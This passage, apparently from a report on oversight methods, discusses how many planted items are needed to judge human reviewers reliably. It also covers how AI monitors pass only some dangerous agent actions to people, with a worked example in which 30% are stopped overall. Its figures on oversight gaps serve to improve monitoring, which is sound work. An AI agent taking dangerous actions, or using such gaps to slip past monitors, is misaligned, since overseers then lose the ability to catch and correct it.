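Ten planted items are far too few to judge an individual reviewer. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 bad and 100 good items give d′ a standard error of about 0.25, for a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good items. With 400 good items and the same 100 bad ones, it falls to 0.16. With ten of each, the same approximation gives about 0.8, so a good reviewer could easily look useless. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups,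 required about 100 planted images per screener. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a result affects someone's job, required between 357 and 728. A team should use the results to choose a queue order, and should delete reviewers' names after the analysis.

A catch rate measured in the queue also covers only the actions that reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, because AI monitors do most of the checking. It proposes planting flaws across all the agents' activity and measuring the share that neither the monitors nor people identify. If the monitors pass half of the dangerous actions to reviewers and let the rest run, reviewers who catch 60% of what they see stop 30% overall. A better queue order could raise that to at most 50%.
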